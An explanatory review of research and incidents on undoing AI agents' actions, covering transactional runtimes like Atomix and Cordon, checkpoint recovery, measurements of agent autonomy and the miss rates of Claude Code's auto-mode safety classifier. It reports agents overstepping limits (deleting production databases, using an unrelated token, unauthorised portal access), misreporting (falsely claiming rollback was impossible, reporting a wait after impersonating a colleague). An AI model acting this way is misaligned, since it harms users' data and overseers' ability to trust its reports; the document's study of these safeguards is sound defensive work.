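Patil and colleagues argued for checking an agent's results after it acts, and built a prototype called GoEX to put this into practice. GoEX prepared an undo for each action that could be reversed, and restricted what the agent could access when an action couldn't be. They called this restriction damage confinement. In their example, a user might accept that an agent sometimes sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not want it to have access to her bank.

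When the agent sent a request to a web service, GoEX could ask the language model to write the matching undo. It stored each request with its undo in a table and recorded whether the undo had worked, aiming to let the model be wrong at most once. Even one failure could be serious if the request made a large payment. An undo that worked once also may not fully reverse a later request, since deleting one Slack message doesn't reverse an action that sent three. Developers who needed a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to those actions.

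For databases, GoEX could either hold a transaction open until the user approved the result or commit it at once and rely on a reverse command written by the model. Holding it open let the database cancel the change exactly, but other users might have to wait. To test the reverse command, GoEX had the model make up a small version of the database in a sealed container, ran the action and the undo there, and compared the contents before and after. The model wrote the action, the undo and the test, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. If the model failed to account for the fact that deleting a customer also deletes her orders, its test database might contain no orders, and an undo that restored only the customer would pass.

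GoEX used a simpler method to confine damage. It searched the user's request for the name of a service and gave the agent credentials for that service only. An agent asked to send a Slack message could not access the user's bank account, though it could still send the wrong message to the wrong person.

Patil and colleagues published no measurements of how well any of this worked. They also accepted that checking afterwards doesn't suit every job. They wrote that tasting a cake is probably better than reading the recipe, but that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

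### When a booking becomes final

Most agent software treats an action as final once the tool replies. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that separates the reply from the commit. In the paper's example, an agent booking a holiday reserves a hotel, a car and a flight, then emails a confirmation. The agent can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the email.

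In Atomix, a developer writes a short piece of code for each tool, called an adapter, which specifies what the tool touches and what kind of effect it has. Atomix runs reversible actions, such as reservations, immediately and keeps a compensating action ready. It stages effects that it can hold locally, such as some file writes, and tells the agent that they are staged. It doesn't run irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the commit, and tells the agent only that they are queued.

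If the flight booking fails after the agent has reserved the hotel and the car, Atomix cancels the car, then the hotel, and discards the unsent email. The hotel's fee remains, and Atomix reports it to the operator as unresolved. This is a saga that holds back the steps no compensation could repair. As in any saga, outsiders can see the early steps before a failure cancels them.

If every step succeeds, the software that schedules the agent's work seals the transaction. After that, if a late step tries to add anything, Atomix aborts the transaction. Sealing gives Atomix a complete list of what the transaction read and changed, which it needs to apply the commit rule.

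Atomix numbers pieces of work in order and keeps a marker for each resource, such as one customer's hotel booking. The marker shows how far down the sequence all work on that resource has finished. If *e*(*T*) is the highest number attached to anything transaction *T* read or changed, and *F*(*r*) is the marker for resource *r*, then *T* can commit only when

*F*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed

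Suppose transaction 12 is changing a guest's arrival date while transaction 15 prepares a confirmation for the same booking. Transaction 15 finishes its steps first, but the marker can't reach it until transaction 12 has committed or aborted. This wait keeps transaction 15 from emailing a date that transaction 12 is about to change. Transaction 16 concerns a different guest, so it doesn't have to wait for either one.

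Waiting doesn't help if transaction 15 then uses the old date. Each resource therefore also has a version number, which rises with every committed change. When 12 commits the new date, the version no longer matches the one that 15 read, so Atomix aborts 15 and runs it again. The version rises only when a change goes through Atomix, so if a hotel clerk edits the booking directly, Atomix doesn't detect the change and the agent can still send the wrong date.

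The rule also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. Suppose a transaction is holding back one of the shop's refunds and the email announcing it. Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the email goes first and the bank then rejects the refund, Atomix can retry the refund a few times, stop, and record which action took effect. Ensuring that either both happen or neither does would require cooperation from the bank and the mail server, which ordinary services don't offer.

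### Testing with tools that fail

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a set of tests for agents, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 choosing the actions. They made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before doing anything, some did the work but lost the reply, some ran twice, some timed out, and sometimes the compensating action failed. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent finished it and left no duplicates or half-undone changes.

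Atomix's developers compared it with their own simplified versions of older methods. One of these, checkpoint replay, saves the agent's progress and repeats the later steps after a failure. Another reserves something first, then confirms or cancels it. A further test measured unwanted emails, and another had four agents work on the same two orders while tools failed.

| Method | Clean tasks, 30% of calls failing | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 | Clean runs with four agents, 30% failing |
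|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

The first column has 30 tasks per method, so Atomix and checkpoint replay differ by a single task. In a larger comparison of 114 runs, with 10% of calls failing, Atomix scored 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Checkpoint replay was therefore about as good as Atomix at finishing tasks, and did worse only in the tests with emails and shared orders.

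Lost replies caused much of the damage. If the shop's agent asks for a refund and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the bank paid. When lost replies were the only fault, at a rate of 10%, agents without protection finished 30% of tasks cleanly, compared with 63% for agents using Atomix. When the only fault was that calls silently ran twice, the unprotected agents finished 73% cleanly and those using Atomix 67%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 30 tasks.

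A 30% failure rate is far harsher than ordinary use, and Mohammadi and colleagues say they chose it to strain the methods. Failures in real services also tend to come in bursts. When failures came in runs of three, at about 12% of calls overall, Atomix finished 67% of tasks cleanly and agents with no protection finished 60%, a difference of two tasks in 30.

The email test is more convincing because it isolates one mechanism. In each of 500 runs, a problem such as a timeout, an outdated read or a failed tool meant the email should not go out. The saga method had already sent the email before it detected most of these problems. Checkpoint replay sent emails again when it repeated the steps. Atomix sent none, so with 95% confidence its true rate of unwanted emails in such a test is below 0.74%. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its result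 by blocking legitimate ones.

Two older methods also sent none of the unwanted emails. This supports holding irreversible actions until the commit, whichever system does it. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix needs less work from developers, with about 17 lines of code per tool against 30 or 50 for the older methods. When they connected the reserve-and-confirm method only to the database, as a developer might by default, it sent unwanted emails in their test of competing plans.

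Several other methods did about as well as Atomix when agents shared orders. Kung and Robinson's optimistic method finished 62% of runs cleanly when 30% of calls failed. Locking the whole job also reached 62%, but it made agents wait about a tenth of a second, and that wait grew quickly with more agents. Atomix adds less than 10 microseconds to a step, but a third of its runs in this test left something wrong.

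These results don't measure whether an action was a good idea. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that broke a rule of the task, and it committed all 22. Atomix can run an extra check just before the commit, and with a suitable check installed it committed none of them. Without one, it would also commit the shop's deletions. Atomix treats database changes as reversible, so it would delete the 4,000 rows immediately and, because no error would occur, make the loss of the 300 telephone customers final.

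### Judging the task as a whole

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) build their runtime around that missing check. Their example is an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads a log that happens to contain an access key, summarises the log, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the staff on duty. Each step looks reasonable to a gate that checks one step at a time, but together the steps may send the key, or something derived from it, to everyone in the channel.

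Cordon holds back an agent's effects until it can check the whole task. It stages file changes in a shadow copy, much as YoloFS does, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. As the task runs, Cordon also records which results fed into which later steps, so it can trace the Slack message back to the summary and the summary back to the log. This record lets it follow the secret even if the summary rewords it, which a filter that searches outgoing text for passwords can't do.

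At the end, Cordon checks the files, the outbox and the record of sources together against the user's request, the authority the user granted and the operator's policy. Its rules include these:

- Nothing derived from a secret may go to a destination that the user hasn't authorised.
- Text from an untrusted source can't justify changing a sensitive file, unless the check specifically allows it.
- A person's approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

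If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the actions held in the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. A person may also have to approve a particular action, which stays in the outbox until she does. The rule on approvals would prevent the kind of open-ended approval that Drift's council signed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each of which led a DeepSeek model to do something harmful. In one, the agent followed a setup note and ran a helper command that looked routine but added a line to the file controlling remote access to the computer. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to use but deleted a very large number of files. An ordinary agent caused the harm in all 45 tasks. Imitations of existing defences, such as sandboxes, tool rules and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected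 the other five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything became permanent.

The design of the comparison favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the imitations of the rival defences, and built the tasks around five kinds of harm that Cordon's own rules describe. The 45 tasks pair nine types of defence with five types of harm, so each defence faced only five tasks, and 14 is the total for all nine. A company would normally use several defences at once, and the test doesn't show how many of the 45 would get past a sandbox, a filter and a set of tool rules working together. Cordon's perfect score shows that its mechanism works on the harms it was designed for, but not how often it would stop attacks that someone else invented.

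A gate can also block too much, so Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on harmless tasks from τ-bench and Terminal-Bench. Agents scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% both ways on Terminal-Bench. These were subsets of unstated size, and a set on which every agent scores 100% can't reveal much. The comparison also leaves out how often Cordon asked for approval during harmless work, which matters because Cordon may stop a summary of a log that contains a key, even if the summary doesn't contain the key.

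On the 45 harmful tasks, approving every action that Cordon flagged lengthened the average task by 23%, from 26 seconds to 31. Rejecting them shortened it by 7%, because the agent stopped before finishing the harmful task.

In a small test, Chen and colleagues scripted five agent failures and ran each three times. Cordon's rollback left no stray changes, and the next step of the job worked every time. A simple restore in Git, the version-control tool many programmers would use for this, left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git ignores files that nobody has told it to track. A more thorough Git cleanup removed those, but failed when the agent had changed a file's access permissions.

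Cordon would handle the shop's mistake better than Atomix would. It would hold the mass deletion in the shadow copy, a limit on the number of deletions could stop it, and the manager could look through the list of customers. But the shop asked for a mass deletion, so the manager might approve it without noticing the telephone customers. Cordon's rules cover secrets, permissions and scale, so they would not check whether those customers were really dormant.

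### When the label is wrong

Both runtimes depend on people describing the tools correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by making deliberate mistakes in Atomix's adapters. When they labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. In a separate test of 200 runs for each mistake, the results depended on the kind of error:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 runs |
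|---|---|
| Wrong kind of effect | 17 irreversible actions got out |
| Missing compensating action | 35 got out, with an alert |
| Too few resources listed | 66 conflicts between agents |
| Too many resources listed | No harm, but agents wait more often |

A mislabelled tool is hard to notice while every transaction succeeds, because an email sent early looks the same as one sent on time. A company could use the tool for months before an aborted task exposed the mistake.

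Such mistakes are likely, since many draft labels in Sufi's review understated how hard a tool's effects were to undo. In a runtime like Atomix, each of those labels might have let an action run when it should have waited. Listing too many resources is the safe mistake in the table, and a developer can be similarly cautious about effects by treating any unfamiliar tool as irreversible, though this adds delay.

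The adapters for all 20 tools in Atomix's prototype came to only 331 lines, which one person could review in an afternoon. GoEX had a worse problem, because the model could supply the undo itself and nobody had to review it.

Cordon relies less on labels to track file changes. It runs each command in a sandbox on a copy of the workspace and records which files actually changed, regardless of the command's description. This is how it caught the helper command that altered remote access. For outside services, someone must still declare what each tool does, and Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when a declaration is wrong. Cordon doesn't protect against tools it can't observe, such as some plugins.

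### Rolling back to a state that never existed

Many agents already have some form of undo. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints of an agent's work and return to them after a failure. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the conversation and the agent's place in its workflow. Cline, a coding agent, saves project files and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, saves a whole machine, including the programs running on it.

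Each can restore exactly what it saved and still put the agent in a situation that never occurred. Suppose an agent repairs a faulty file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. The user then restores the files from before the repair but keeps the conversation. The agent now has a broken file and a genuine record of a passed test, so it may release the file without testing it again. Wu and colleagues say that recovery should preserve execution continuity, meaning that the facts an agent carries forward must all fit one possible history. They describe five ways in which it can fail:

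| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on | The agent remembers approving a settings file, but the system has rebuilt the file from an old template |
| Saved parts come from different moments | Files from before a repair return beside test results from after it |
| The outside world has moved on | An old mailing list returns, with someone on it who has since left the company |
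| A repeated step turns out differently | A randomised test finds a fault, but after a rollback it samples other cases and passes |
| An outside effect outlasts the agent's record of it | The agent creates an access key, forgets it in a rollback and creates another, leaving the first active |

Saving more of the computer's state helps with the first two problems, but even a complete copy of the machine doesn't include the bank's records or the mailing list's current members. Among the 12 systems, Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for rechecking the agent's beliefs about the outside world when it resumes, or for tying outside effects to checkpoints.

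Wu and colleagues deliberately exploited such gaps in three agent systems without tampering with any checkpoint. One system released malicious code as verified, another forwarded mail from a real mailbox, and the third paid an invoice twice on a single approval. The researchers also ran 347 benchmark tasks through five systems and found that recovery failures were common, though the pattern depended on what each system saved.

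The fifth problem is repeated actions, which caused the 200 unwanted emails that checkpoint replay sent in Atomix's test. Services often guard against repeats with an idempotency key, a code attached to a request so that the service can ignore a second copy. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this works less well for agents, because an agent's model writes a new request instead of resending the same one as a conventional program does. A key calculated from the first request's wording may not match the second. It would be safer to tie the key to the approval, so that one approval can produce only one payment however the agent words the request.

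Cordon recovers from crashes more cautiously than replay does. It resends an outside message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon leaves it for a person to sort out, because the records can't show how far the command got. This prevents duplicates, but a job may sit unfinished until someone looks at it.

### Undoing the work but keeping the mistake

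Even when a rollback restores everything correctly, the agent may repeat what it did. Wang and colleagues studied where errors began in 95 failed runs of agent teams, mostly on research questions and programming. The error typically began less than a fifth of the way through the run. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have carried it forward again.

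Agents' own attempts at recovery did worse. In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. They typically chose a different next action and kept the false belief behind the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the system recorded evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading that evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. They didn't rerun any task with such a judge, so this is an upper estimate.

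Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, did the classifying, and no person independently checked a sample. Earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of these Claude placed the start of the error within one step of their mark. Some of the difference is expected, because an error can begin before the step that makes failure certain. The counts are best read as rough proportions.

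Those runs also can't show how often an agent's outside effects need undoing, since almost none of them touched a system that anyone else used. There is little research on undoing such effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information, including records of outside commitments, from one task to the next. It finds much more work on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or recovering it, and it describes rollback as the rarest capability. The survey covers a selection of works, so it can show where research is concentrated but not how many products lack an undo.

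Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix, their own system, with 11 other systems and methods. They credited only GoEX and SAFEFLOW with holding back irreversible actions, both with reservations, and they acknowledge that developers can build a gate for such actions by hand in Temporal, a widely used workflow system. Atomix and Cordon are both research prototypes. Atomix runs in a single process, so a company whose agents work on many machines would need to add a shared record of what has finished and what has committed.

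Wang and colleagues describe an earlier run in which an agent changed a shared system. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to its state before the renaming would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

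## AI agents in use: measurements, incidents and rules

Researchers chose most of these test tasks because something was likely to go wrong in them, so the results can't show how often agents in ordinary use take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough count of these.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. Privacy limits kept staff from reading the calls, so Claude read each one, with the instructions and conversation that led up to it, and classified it.

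Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls took irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. It found that 80% of the calls had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring a person's approval, and that 73% had some kind of human involvement.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. But some customers may have staff who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

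The headline figures don't show how many of the irreversible calls had safeguards. If safeguards were as common on these calls as on the rest, about 1,600 of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample had none. Developers may protect irreversible calls better, but human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Irreversible tools seem to be much more common than irreversible calls, since Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put about a fifth of tools in the most severe class. The comparison is loose because the two counts use different definitions and different sets of tools, but it suggests that a company could hold every irreversible call for a check and rarely interrupt its agents.

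### What 0.8% adds up to

Suppose each call has the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, whatever came before it. The chance that a run of *n* calls includes at least one irreversible action is then

1 − 0.992ⁿ

Irreversible actions would be rare among calls, but the chance that a job includes at least one would be 8% for ten calls, 55% for 100 and 91% for 300.

The calls are probably not independent. Anthropic's sample can't show whether they are, because Anthropic couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same run, but an agent that answers customers' letters sends messages all day, while one that tidies code may never send any. If 8% of the calls from one agent in ten were irreversible, the other nine agents never made such a call, and all ten made equally many calls, the average would still be 0.8%. But only about one 100-call run in ten would include an irreversible action, and that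 run would include about eight.

Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. Software work accounts for nearly half the calls, and much of it is file edits that a user can reverse. An agent that looks up an order and then emails the customer makes two calls, one of them irreversible, but it hardly affects the overall share. The share of irreversible calls for a typical agent could therefore be well above 0.8%.

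Because irreversible calls are so rare, small errors in classification also matter. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 250 of the other calls as irreversible, half of the 0.8% would be mistakes, and the chance that a 100-call run includes at least one irreversible call would fall from 55% to 33%. If Claude missed as many irreversible calls as it found, that chance would rise to 80%. Some of the actions may not have been real, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades took place or were part of a test.

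### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

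Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs that need more correction. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may only mean that people had found the setting that turns these requests off. People who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly. If the user checks only at the end of a 45-minute turn, the agent can spend 44 minutes building on a mistake it made in the first minute.

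Based on these habits, Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It suggests they ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent and gains if users can run it with fewer approval prompts. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, and it acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. Intervening can stop an agent's next action but can't recall a sent email, so the advice suits the reversible actions that make up most of the sample much better than the irreversible 0.8%.

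Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, about 11% of these stops were to get approval before an action. An agent that asks at the right moments would provide a useful check, but users have no guarantee that it will ask before an action that matters.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his live production database.

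Lemkin described what followed in posts on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options he had.

Replit's manual was also unclear about whether a rollback would restore live data. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback discards database changes along with everything else. But the guide also described the rollback as affecting the "development environment", which a worried customer might not take to include live data. Replit had let an agent working in development reach the production database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable, and the company began separating development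 from production automatically. It also improved its rollback and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

According to Vanlightly's essay *Remediation*, Lemkin recovered his data only because he ignored the agent's advice. A more trusting user might have accepted the loss and re-entered the records by hand. An agent that has just misjudged a deletion may misjudge the recovery too, so the software around it should list the available undo options without relying on the agent.

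The second case took longer to put right. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a staging environment, a test copy of the service. According to Upsun, a hosting company, it ran into a mismatch between login credentials and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that held the database. It found an unrelated access token on the computer and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds.

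PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. His account and the later reports give this timeline:

| When (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume and the backups stored with it |
| Within ten minutes | Crane tells Railway |
| Saturday 25 April | After 30 hours, Crane still doesn't know whether Railway can recover the data |
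| Sunday 26 April, evening | Railway's chief executive steps in and recovers it |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces the recovery |
| By Friday 1 May | Railway adds a 48-hour undo to deletions of this kind |

Upsun says that Crane waited about 30 hours for the recovery, but that seems to be how long he had waited when he wrote his post. The full wait, from Friday afternoon to Sunday evening, was more than two days. Until the recovery, the newest backup he could use was three months old.

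Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours so the customer could undo the deletion. But the agent sent its request through the API, where an older version of the same command deleted the volume immediately. Railway also kept separate backups in another location for disasters, but the deletion made them look unavailable on Crane's screen, so he had no way to know that his data might still exist.

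The agent should also never have been able to reach the production volume. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project or one environment within it. The token on Crane's computer worked for everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website made this the easiest kind to create. A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to judge whether it was wise.

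*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the recovered data was apparently complete. Both owners therefore got their data back, but they can't represent everyone whose agent deletes something, because people post about dramatic losses and publicity may have helped Crane get a chief executive's attention on a Sunday.

People also notice a deleted database quickly, but other mistakes can take much longer to find. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found in mid-August that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June. A 48-hour undo window would have expired long before that discovery.

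### How developers sort actions

Most research on classifying actions sorts them by how hard their effects are to undo. Zhai and colleagues classify actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible, much as Atomix does. They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. A developer can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, and if it is low, users will find it hard to change their minds halfway through the task.

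They infer that if a quarter of the tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a quarter of the agent's steps will be too. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent may read files hundreds of times and send one email. The ratio is more useful for identifying which tools need attention than for predicting how often they will cause trouble.

Once an agent has sent the wrong email, a better model can't reduce the harm. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancel function or moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

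Li, Wang and colleagues' *MemTX* (2026), a system for agents that share a memory, uses a simpler scheme. It classes tools as reversible or irreversible, and its gate holds up only irreversible calls. For example, a support agent might look up an order and note that the customer may be eligible for a refund. The note is tentative at first, and the agent can't issue the refund until the note has passed checks on its source, its date and any conflicting notes. If the gate blocks the refund, it returns a reason, so the agent can settle the note's status and try again.

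Li and colleagues tested nine methods with five models on 60 tasks with planted errors and 30 without. MemTX was the only method that caused no harm with any model, though its developers also wrote the tasks. They admit that fixed labels are flawed because a refund may be easy to cancel until it settles and impossible afterwards.

The PocketOS deletion shows a similar problem. On the same day, deleting a volume was reversible through Railway's website but irreversible through its API, so the correct label depended on which route the agent took. A more useful label would name the route and a deadline, such as "restorable from the website until 3 p.m. on Sunday". The agent's software could then treat the action as provisional and warn someone before the deadline.

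Companies also sort actions by who might suffer. gu-log (2026) describes the default rules of Claude Code's auto mode. More than 20 rules fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it out
- weakening security
- reaching outside the trusted area
- avoiding review or affecting other people

By default, the trusted area is only the code repository the agent works in, but a company can add its own websites and storage. Auto mode lets the agent install software the project already lists and save changes to its own working branch.

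Some of these rules cover actions that look easy to reverse, such as changing a security setting, because of what somebody might do before the change is undone. Povey's *tudo* left this gap open.

Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes shows why one test isn't enough to decide which actions to check first. One agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, which the company could restore if anyone still had a copy. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster. A rule against deletions would have allowed that, but the safe response is to replace the token. A third tried to change the structure of a production database, and undoing that would have depended on the company's backups.

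### Automated checks in place of prompts

Claude Code now mostly uses a model to apply sorting rules. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans and stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. Large companies and customers who use the model through cloud providers still had to switch auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month.

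Hyrax reports that in the test with planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked them as often late in a session as early on, while the human testers' blocking rate fell. It also reports that users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Hyrax attributes this to people reading plans but clicking through prompts. That is probably part of the reason, but a plan also contains more choices to disagree with, and someone may reject a plan only to ask for a small change.

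How many bad actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's test of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, reported by gu-log, the full system missed 5.7%. The strictest outside test is in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Researchers wrote 128 versions of four maintenance jobs, such as clearing out old branches and restarting services, varying how precise the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried them out in auto mode. Another Claude model, with some human checking, judged whether each of Sonnet's 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised.

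Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or about 20%.

| Test of auto mode | Bad actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in coding sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous maintenance jobs | 142 | 81% |

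The gap between 17% and 81% is too large to be due to chance. The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The maintenance jobs were harder because the researchers deliberately left unclear how much the user had authorised, and misjudging consent was already the classifier's main weakness in Anthropic's own test. The 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work, but it may be close for a user who gives vague instructions about shared systems.

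Auto mode allows some kinds of action without asking the classifier, so only 160 of the 253 actions reached it. The published rates imply that the classifier wrongly approved 64 of the 115 missed actions and that the other 51 never reached it. Skipping the check saves time only if the skipped actions are harmless, and in this test more than half of the 93 skipped actions were harmful.

These rates are too high for an action that nobody can undo. With the illustrative numbers in the earlier cost formula, an upfront check on risky emails is worth having only if it misses fewer than about 8% of the bad ones, and only the test with invented data theft had a miss rate below that. For a file edit with a saved copy, even a poor check is acceptable, because the user can restore the file.

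### Making more actions undoable

A developer who can't make the checker more accurate can often make the action easier to take back.

The simplest way to check an agent's changes before they take effect is to have it prepare a draft. On Railway, a customer's changes, such as adding a service, changing a setting or removing a database, take effect only when they press "deploy". Before that, they see a list of all the changes and can drop any of them. Railway's own agent has to stage destructive changes like this. The PocketOS agent bypassed this step by using the API, so drafts protect data only if the agent has no other way to make the change.

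Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that the tools are to blame when agents wipe databases. Prisma, the database software company that published the post on its blog, has removed the database reset command from the latest version of its software. This prevents one common accident, but an agent with the database password can still send its own delete command to the database.

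Soft deletion hides deleted data at first and erases it later. The data looks deleted to the agent and everyone else, so work can continue, but an administrator can restore it until then. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now be recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted on the website already were.

The period has to be longer than people are likely to take to notice a deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Seven days would cover a weekend and a short holiday, but the deleted data would have to be stored for longer. Nobody might notice for a month that the shop's telephone customer records were missing, because some of those customers order only once a month. The agent also mustn't be able to shorten the period or empty the store of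 deleted data, or it could make a deletion permanent while trying to free disk space.

Abdelwahab wrote that the PocketOS problem "can't happen" again, but soft deletion covers only the object that somebody deletes. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer accidentally ran a command that erased a database's contents but left the volume in place, so Railway's hold on deleted volumes did not help. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. People replied that the case was completely different and that Railway could do nothing without a backup. The agent that deletes the shop's 4,000 customer rows would also leave the volume in place, so the shop needs soft deletion for rows, such as a column that marks a customer as closed.

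Some email services hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send", which helps people who spot their own mistake immediately. That delay won't help when an agent has chosen the wrong customers without detecting the mistake, because its user may not look for 45 minutes. The system should hold an agent's message until the user has seen it or a check has passed. If neither has happened by a deadline, the system should remind somebody instead of sending the message. Urgent messages, such as a warning that a parcel will arrive in ten minutes, can't wait that long and need a check that finishes in time.

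Undo interfaces help users who find a mistake much later. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose a command line that accepts requests in ordinary English. In their example, a user asks it to delete all log files in a folder. It isn't clear whether this includes subfolders or hidden files, and the user may learn how the model interpreted the request only after the files are gone.

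YoloFS hides an agent's changes from other programs until the user commits them, and after that the user can no longer undo them. NaSh changes the real files immediately, so other programs can use them, and keeps the old versions. The user can still reverse an operation weeks later, as long as the disk has room for those versions. When space runs out, the system can erase the oldest ones first.

The system saves a separate set of files for each operation, so a user can undo an earlier mistake without losing later work, or restore a single file. It also lists every file that an operation added, changed or deleted.

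Working on the real files, however, lets mistakes spread to other programs, and later work can depend on the operation the user wants to undo. NaSh could compare version numbers to detect that two operations had changed the same file, then prompt the user to decide what to do. It would have more trouble if the agent installed one program and then another that relies on it. Undoing only the first installation would break the second program, even though the two installations had changed none of the same files. Gyawali and colleagues leave such conflicts to the user for now, and their paper describes the design without measuring how well it works.

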